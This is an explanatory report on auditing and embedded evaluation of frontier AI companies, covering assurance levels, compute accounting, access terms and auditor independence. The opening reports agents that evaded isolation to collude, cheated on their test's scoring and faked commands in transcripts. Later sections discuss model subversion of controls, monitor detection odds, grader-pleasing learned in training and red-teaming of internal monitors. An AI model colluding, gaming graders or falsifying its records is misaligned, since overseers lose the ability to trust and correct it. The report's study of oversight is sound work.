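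METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test was scored so they could cheat on it.

METR also checked whether the transcripts were complete. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the action that had produced each one, and estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board. The accuracy of the records was harder to establish, because in about 7% of transcripts the agents had faked some of the commands they appeared to run. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out better ones.

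OpenAI set the dates METR's investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR could not experiment on the internal model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. To review the transcripts in time, METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents, The Decoder reports.

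### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which combine access, time and method in one scale. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
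| Added access | Black-box access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal information about one system | Grey-box access; samples of training logs and data; computing, incident and decision records; staff across several teams | White-box access to all models; all training data; any process or decision | Tamper-evident logs throughout; short-notice inspections of sites |
| Methods | Auditors' own tests; reading documents; a few interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests; comparing policy with practice | Automated monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Several independent teams; hardware checks; rewards for whistleblowers |
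| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that are hard to elicit; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Collusion by several parties; compromised monitoring or hardware | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in cryptography |
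| Rough cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Expected readiness | Already possible | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

The scale is a proposal, not an established standard, and Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates highly uncertain. Their readiness dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments beginning soon. Several authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research.

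The estimates may be too low for work that uses a lot of AI. METR used about $400,000 in free computing credits in the Hugging Face investigation alone. That investigation drew on raw logs and staff interviews, as an AAL-2 audit would, but it lasted six days and covered one incident.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves, but still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

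### From finding errors to finding deception

The biggest difference between adjacent levels is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can find honest mistakes and carelessness, while audits at AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also meant to find deliberate deception.

To detect deliberate omissions, auditors need evidence that Larkfield would find hard to falsify. If Larkfield removes the records of every release that skipped sign-off, auditors will find none of those releases, however many of the remaining records they check.

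One possibility is compute accounting, which means tracking how a company uses its computing power. Suppose Larkfield has 10,000 AI chips. Over 90 days they could run for

10,000 × 24 × 90 = 21.6 million chip-hours

Larkfield's declared training, testing and customer use add up to 18 million chip-hours, and idle or broken chips account for another 2 million. The remaining 1.6 million is enough to run 1,000 chips for about 67 days. The gap could come from poor record-keeping or a secret training run, and the auditors would have to find out which.

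Larkfield could still cheat by tampering with the meters or renting chips under another name. At AAL-3, auditors assume that their monitoring works. At AAL-4, they instead check the hardware itself and try to defeat their own verification methods. Brundage and colleagues think this level might be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Even AAL-4 is mainly designed to catch a company that cheats. A model that hides its abilities is a separate problem, because the company may not know about them either. Experiments by Taylor and colleagues suggest that full access to the weights would not reliably solve this problem.

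Companies can also refuse access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses without a good reason, as financial auditors do. METR was in a weaker position when it prepared its *Frontier Risk Report*, because it let each company withdraw without public notice until that company had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers would not have known if a fifth company had taken part and left.

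### How companies can give access safely

Auditors can do the most sensitive work on the company's premises, using its computers. The company can log what they open, give them accounts that expire and stop them from taking copies away. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. But the company may be able to watch the auditors work and learn what their tests contain.

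If auditors work off-site, the company can lend them secured devices that it monitors. It can also let them send programs to its servers and receive only the results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets auditors run any process on a model without copying its weights. Auditors might first develop their tests on a mock model with mock data. The company still has to control which results it returns, because someone with enough output probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design.

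Some information is too sensitive to share with a whole audit team. Companies negotiating a merger often handle this problem with a "clean team", a small group that sees the secrets but has no part in decisions where it could misuse them. Similarly, an auditor of an AI company could let two people read the details of a training method and tell their colleagues only whether those details support the company's claim.

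A secure enclave can protect both the company's secrets and the auditors'. It is a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The company loads its model, the auditors load their test questions, and only the agreed results come out. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues say such tools still need to become more efficient at large computations.

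Auditors also need to know that the model they tested is the one customers use. They can check this with hardware attestation. Suppose Larkfield's auditors approve a model and calculate a *hash* of its weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. Later, a secure chip in Larkfield's data centre calculates the hash of the model answering customers and signs the result with a secret key that Larkfield can't copy. If the signature is genuine and the hashes match, the weights are the same.

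A match verifies only what the auditors included in the hash. Larkfield could loosen a filter without changing the weights, so the hash should also cover the filters and the model's standing instructions. An easier method is to ask both models the same questions many times and compare the patterns in their answers, but this could miss a small change. Brundage and colleagues include this comparison at AAL-2 and reserve hardware attestation for AAL-4.

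### The companies' case for limits, and the reply

AI companies have good reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Evaluators often need versions of the model with the safeguards off, which would also be useful to hackers. An evaluator who works with several companies could accidentally pass on trade secrets. Logs and training data may contain personal information that the company has a legal duty to protect.

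Every additional person with access also gives attackers another way in. Fortune (2026) reported in April that an unauthorised group had reached Claude Mythos Preview, partly because one member was an Anthropic contractor. Citing Bloomberg, Fortune said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Evaluators have had security problems of their own. METR (2026) disclosed two in August 2026. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, and a flaw in the software disabled the login check. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key that METR used to access a developer's public models, then used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use so much computing power and the developer had given it the credits for free.

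In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain only results from public models, but it also held some sensitive outputs. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers never found it and that neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive data.

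METR keeps its most sensitive data and keys apart from everything else. This separation worked in March, when the researcher had no sensitive access and the stolen key gave access only to public models, but it failed in May because sensitive data was in the wrong database. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

Evaluators' mistakes can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test. In the three hacking incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the test environment belonged to Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the environment's internet connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic concluded that evaluators' systems need the same extra monitoring and protection as its own test environments.

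Casper and colleagues reply that companies already trust their employees with these secrets. Employees may be more likely than auditors to pass knowledge to a competitor, because AI companies regularly try to hire each other's researchers. Casper and colleagues think that with technical, physical and legal controls, the risk from auditors need not be much greater than the risks companies already accept. Other industries manage this risk, though financial auditors also face legal penalties that AI auditors mostly do not.

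METR's incidents are a strong argument against sending weights or confidential records to evaluators, but a weaker one against deep access on the company's own premises, since both began on systems outside the AI companies. Small evaluators may even prefer to work on site, because they would have fewer secrets to protect. Someone would still have to make sure the company couldn't use its control of the building to influence the audit.

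### Why conclusions expire

An audit describes a company at a particular time. METR's assessment window for the *Frontier Risk Report* ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, so the findings were about two months old when the report came out.

Small changes can also make a conclusion out of date. Suppose Larkfield makes one update a day, and each has a 1% chance of changing something the auditors relied on. The chance that nothing they relied on has changed after n updates is 0.99ⁿ, which is 74% after 30 days, 50% after 69 days and less than 3% after a year. An annual certificate would probably be out of date for most of the year it covers.

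Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each part of a company as often as it tends to change. Auditors could examine things that change slowly, such as the safety committee's powers and the company's culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as filters and the model's behaviour. At Larkfield, auditors might check every year whether the head of sales can still overrule the committee and retest the hiring tool whenever the model inside it changes, while software would send an alert whenever someone edits a filter.

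In aviation, an organisation has to apply for an amended approval if changes mean that it no longer meets the requirements. But AI companies update their systems much more often, and nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, Larkfield's auditors will have to reopen their work almost every day. If it is too high, a series of small changes could make the system unsafe without triggering a review. Software can detect an edit to a filter, but a person who understands the system still has to decide whether the edit matters.

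## Evaluators who work inside AI companies

Embedded evaluators belong to an outside organisation but work inside an AI company, with access close to that of its own staff. They can notice a changed filter or training method without waiting for the next audit. Several leaders of AI companies called for embedded evaluators in September 2026. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed terms with evaluators, and METR had published a large assessment from inside Anthropic.

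### The September 2026 pledges

The pledges grew out of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to develop its most capable models more slowly. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Amodei's first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has slowed down, because it could train a stronger model and not release it.

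Amodei therefore proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the company's training methods as well as its finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Amodei said Anthropic would do this whether or not its rivals did.

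OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a more formal commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, this is much weaker than a promise of employee-level access. A company could probably keep it by giving an outsider ten days to test a finished model.

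Gyges objected to the comparison with banks, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR has too few staff and too many ties to the company to act as a check. Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. But an evaluator without legal powers can still tell the public what it has found if the company has agreed to let it publish, so much depends on the terms of that agreement.

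### Five conditions for credible embedding

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out the terms they wanted in an open letter on 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, asked for at least five things:

1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. No frontier developer owns or governs them, has other significant business with them or makes payment depend on what they find.
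2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can talk directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and the redaction process has a time limit.
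4. The company can't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and their funding would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff. The exception is sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

The signatories offer a useful test for the fifth condition, which is to compare an evaluator's access with that of the senior employees who do similar risk assessments for the company. If Larkfield's own risk team can open the training logs but an embedded evaluator has to ask for extracts, the evaluator doesn't have employee-level access, even if Larkfield says it does.

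Some signatories work for organisations such as Transluce, METR and SecureBio, which would place evaluators inside AI companies, so they have an interest in generous terms. The letter also calls for more public transparency and wider access for researchers outside the companies, and doesn't present embedding as enough by itself.

### Apollo Research's four claims

Evaluators with access to a company's offices and systems still have to decide what to look for. Apollo Research starts with claims that the company's safety argument depends on, and looks for evidence that would confirm or refute each one.

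Its pilot at OpenAI concerns *subversion*, in which a model tries to undermine its own alignment or the controls on it, or those of its successors. OpenAI's plan for the pilot, which Mowshowitz quotes, lists four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to attempt subversion.
- Strong tests, including deliberate efforts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
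- If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

A record of no attempts during internal use means little if OpenAI could not have noticed one. Suppose a company's models made ten attempts in a year. If its monitors had an independent 50% chance of catching each attempt, they would have about a 0.1% chance of missing all ten (0.5¹⁰). If they had only a 5% chance of catching each one, they would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten (0.95¹⁰). A clean record would therefore be strong evidence at the higher detection rate but almost worthless at the lower one.

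Embedding helps most with the claim about training. In joint work with OpenAI, Apollo Research found that models can come to favour satisfying a grader over doing what the user asked as reinforcement learning goes on. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) This shows that training can teach a model something its developer didn't intend, though it isn't subversion. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would struggle to work out when the preference appeared. At OpenAI, Apollo Research can compare checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training.

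Apollo Research plans two reports, the first on training incentives and the second on the other three claims. Each will list the questions the evaluators couldn't assess.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. METR had asked for this after its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which Anthropic could have blocked. The arrangement also differs greatly from METR's test of Mythos 5.1, published six weeks earlier, when Anthropic could edit the summary.

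Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with Hugging Face. Its other evaluators get less access than METR does and have more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with four organisations, each covering a defined question.

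| Evaluator and host | What it examines | What it can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how the company manages them | Internal tools and information, with "employee-like" access | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, records and monitoring systems; researchers | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information; extra rules for what staff say |
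| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results about internal-only models |
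| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The OpenAI pilots are short. Apollo Research has six people there for four months, and Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December. METR's pilot covers one training run, within which METR sets its own priorities and can design its own experiments. In an earlier three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research each supplied one person to attack OpenAI's internal monitoring, and they found several new weaknesses. METR has tentatively agreed to test the monitors again.

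Goodfire's role is harder to call a third-party check. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful to OpenAI, but it is closer to helping a developer with its own testing than to telling outsiders whether the developer's claims are true.

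Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of any of the agreements. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR also took no payment from Anthropic for its November assessment. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and may screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. A company could use such a right to keep out its sharpest critics, so it would help if evaluators published how many people it rejected.

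Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. But Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good compromise for any audit with a fixed scope, because the company can refuse access but can't hide the refusal. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

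The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more damaging. Apollo Research's main argument for embedding evaluators was that some of the worst risks arise inside a company, before release. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. If it finds that the model deceives its testers, it can tell the committee but not the public.

Apollo Research faces a different restriction. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over what its own staff can reveal. For example, an engineer might say that a team ignored a warning from the monitors. If there is no written record and OpenAI won't confirm the story, Apollo Research can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something,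 and explain how this limits its conclusions. However, OpenAI is not allowed to ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Transluce, which negotiated one of the agreements, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but concluded that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

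OpenAI, by contrast, says that evaluators receive some of the same resources as its researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs, and presents the pilots as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge. Both accounts can be true, because Altman had promised more than OpenAI committed to under the accord.

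Limiting evaluators' access can be reasonable, because someone checking alignment tests doesn't need to read every engineer's messages, and narrower access is easier to secure. But when a company defines the question and selects the material, it also limits what evaluators can discover by chance. METR's most useful discovery in its 2025 pilot at Anthropic came from following up an answer that turned out to be wrong. If OpenAI chooses which of its alignment tests Transluce sees, Transluce can judge those tests but can't assume the rest are as good.

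Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic gives a better idea of what evaluators can learn from inside a company. METR wanted to know how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's AI research and development. METR (2026) had raised this issue in its May review of Anthropic's previous risk report and advised the company to report evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

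Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews, whereas METR had held only one by the time it published its 2025 pilot review. They also examined employee surveys and internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and AI use.

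The assessment began a month before Amodei's pledge, and only its last two weeks came after Anthropic announced employee-like access, so it isn't a full trial of the new terms. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

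The estimate relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
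| The same index, analysed in other reasonable ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |

Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast in the last year as it had before. The confidence interval overstates how certain this acceleration is, because it covers random variation within one method but not the choice of method. The acceleration almost disappears under a different but still reasonable analysis.

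METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic did, which would distort the comparison. They have opposite implications for how much to trust the headline figure.

An index of this kind also has no natural unit. Ten points near the top of the scale may represent more or less useful ability than ten points near the bottom, so gaining points twice as fast doesn't necessarily mean that useful ability is growing twice as fast. And the benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so a model could improve quickly at those while improving more slowly at less clear-cut tasks, such as choosing which experiment to run.

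METR then estimated how much of the acceleration came from AI. Its guess was most of it, perhaps 80%, again with substantial uncertainty. If that share applies to the extra speed, the arithmetic for a doubling is

1 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) = 1.2

so without AI's help Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI adds the other 0.8. If the true acceleration were only 1.3, AI would be adding about 0.24. If it were 3, AI would be adding 1.6.

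METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. This removes one alternative to AI as the explanation, but others remain, such as a better training method that people devised without AI's help. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

The assessment also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that, by naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, might be less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. Failing to find a bottleneck in eleven weeks is weak evidence that none exists, especially since some may appear only at higher speeds.

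Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3.

On the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, the assessment comes closest to AAL-2, the second of four levels. METR spent almost three months on it, interviewed staff and took much of its evidence from internal records rather than a written summary. But the assessment examined only one question, while an AAL-2 audit would cover more of the company's risks and include deeper access to its models. The assessment is much further from AAL-3, because METR would have had little chance of noticing if Anthropic had carefully falsified its records of computing power.

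### What Anthropic told the public and what it told METR

While it was inside Anthropic, METR also reviewed the section on automated research in the company's August 2026 risk report, with access to both the public version and a private one. METR could accept that the risks were low and still think the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, because that threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arises.

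In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below a factor of two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's early indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

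The public statement was not false, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but it left out the uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered more than the estimate, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than the error in any of these measurements. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic had ruled out a doubling, when its own staff considered one plausible.

An outsider with only the public report could not have discovered this, because Anthropic had replaced the doubt with a more confident sentence rather than blacking it out. METR's earlier reviews also compared public and private versions, but mostly to judge whether the redactions were fair.

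### Access and evidence

Readers of METR's own assessment had a similar problem, because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

The table shows readers where the argument has gaps, but they still can't judge the missing evidence. This matters more than usual here because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Readers can check some of the benchmark analysis but have to take most of the rest on trust, so they will learn more from the assessment if they trust METR's judgement.

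Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. An evaluator could read all of a company's files without giving the public any evidence, because evidence has to be something others can examine. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Another team couldn't repeat METR's fifteen interviews the way it could rerun a hacking test on a new model.

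Deeper access may even widen the gap between what evaluators know and what they can publish. METR said that none of the four companies in its May *Frontier Risk Report* had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. Six months later, METR had far better evidence from one of those companies but could publish much less of it.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because if METR's evidence showed which uses of AI had sped up research the most, publishing it could help competitors speed up too, which Amodei wants to prevent. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, and Anthropic didn't have to separate them because it had the right to redact any non-public information.

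The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would narrow that right by allowing redactions only to protect critical interests and limiting how long the redaction process can take. Companies could go further and let each redaction expire, since a method that gives a company an advantage in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reading of the ambiguous evidence without publishing any of it.

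Companies could also show the evidence in confidence to someone who represents the public. Liam Byrne (2026), who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December, saying that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers if it became public. Byrne replied the same day. He accepted there was a case for not publishing the material, but said Anthropic could still share it privately with a parliamentary committee. He also said that Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

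Byrne's argument is strong because Anthropic's stated reason applies to publication, which he was no longer requesting. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, or doubt that MPs could interpret evidence that specialists disagreed about. The committee could reduce both problems by sending a few members and a technical adviser to read the report on Anthropic's premises. Byrne noted that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and has called the findings serious. He gave the company until 11 December to provide a confidential copy.

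## Independence: who chooses, pays and supervises the auditor

When a company withholds part of the evidence, as Anthropic did in November, readers have to rely on the evaluator's judgement. They have less reason to trust it if the company chose the evaluator, pays it and can replace it next year. In most industries, including finance, companies choose and pay their auditors and can replace them.

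An auditor can become lenient without being bribed. Larkfield might ask three firms how they would approach the audit and hire the one that sounds easiest to please, and the other two would learn to seem more accommodating. The hired firm knows that a harsh report could lose it next year's contract, so it is tempted to interpret ambiguous evidence in Larkfield's favor.

### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor keeps a client worth F by being lenient and loses the client by being honest. If someone later exposes the leniency, which happens with probability q, the auditor loses L in fines, lawsuits and other clients. The expected cost of leniency is qL, so honesty pays when

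qL > F, or L > F/q

For a client worth $1 million, the loss has to be larger than the amount in the second column:

| Chance of exposure (q) | Loss needed to make honesty pay (L) |
|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million |
| 5% | $20 million |
| 25% | $4 million |
| 50% | $2 million |

A small evaluator may not have $20 million to lose. If its owners can lose at most $5 million, when it closes, honesty pays only if the chance of exposure is above 20%, and heavier fines wouldn't change that.

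The model is crude, because many auditors are honest even when it costs them money, and an honest report doesn't always lose the client. If an honest report loses the client 30% of the time, leniency gains the auditor only $300,000 on average, and a 5% chance of exposure with a $6 million loss is enough to deter it. But q, the chance of exposure, may be very low in AI, because a missed danger often comes to light only if there is an accident or a second team repeats the work.

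### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the effects of removing auditors' conflict of interest comes from factories in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes audit rules that looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same plant for at most three consecutive years. The state's pollution board could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports and shut plants that broke pollution limits.

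Auditors, plants and the board agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or stopped auditing because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

The researchers and the board randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new scheme for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors.

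| | Old scheme | New scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Checks on the auditor | None in practice | Engineering-college staff repeated the measurements from a random 20% of visits |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate third and 35,000 for the least accurate |
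| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 6% |

The researchers also had independent teams measure pollution at plants in the old scheme to check the auditors' figures. The auditors' figures were especially inaccurate for particulates, the fine dust from boiler chimneys. *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre specialising in randomised trials, reports that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. They recorded nearly three-quarters of plants as just below the limit, when only 19% were.

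The new scheme cut false reports by 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit. Some auditors worked under both schemes at the same time and were more accurate under the new one, which is strong evidence that the rules caused the improvement.

The plants' emissions then fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to the old scheme, or 28% according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them.

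In a second experiment, government teams inspected some plants more often, raising the average from 1.4 visits a year to 3.1. Citations more than doubled, but expensive penalties hardly increased. In preliminary results, the estimated fall in pollution was about half that from the new audits and was not statistically significant.

The researchers tested all the changes to the audits together, so we can't tell how much each one contributed. In the model, repeat measurements raise q, and random assignment lowers F because an honest auditor no longer loses business. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $580 per plant per year and guessed that the cleaner air and water were worth about $7,300. They thought both figures were too uncertain to show that the scheme was worth its cost. The board was convinced enough to adopt random assignment across the state in 2015, using software to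 prevent officials and auditors from influencing the choice.

### What carries over to AI

This scheme would soon run short of auditors if it were copied for frontier AI. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the researchers needed, and any certified team could sample chimney emissions. Only a few organisations can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, so a random draw might include just two, and one of those might be unavailable.

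AI evaluators also have very few potential clients. An accounting firm that loses one of 400 equal clients loses 0.25% of its income, while an evaluator that loses one of four equal frontier developers loses 25%. Central payment could therefore matter more in AI than it did in Gujarat, where an auditor who upset one plant could look for another.

Repeat measurements are the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy in AI. The re-checkers there used the same technology and standard procedures as the auditors, typically within a week, so a large mismatch was good evidence of false reporting. AI has no settled measurements of this kind. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that a model can answer the same input differently each time, and that an evaluator's access shapes its whole method. If a second team gets a higher success rate on a hacking test, the first team may have been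 lenient, but it may also have had less time or an older version of the model. METR got very different estimates of Anthropic's acceleration from reasonable analyses of a single index, and a supervisor couldn't fairly cut METR's pay for choosing the wrong one.

Re-checks could still start with work that others can repeat. A second team could rerun a test with the same settings, draw a new sample of releases from the deployment logs, or check that the transcripts support the published scores. These checks would catch invented or careless results but not bad judgement.

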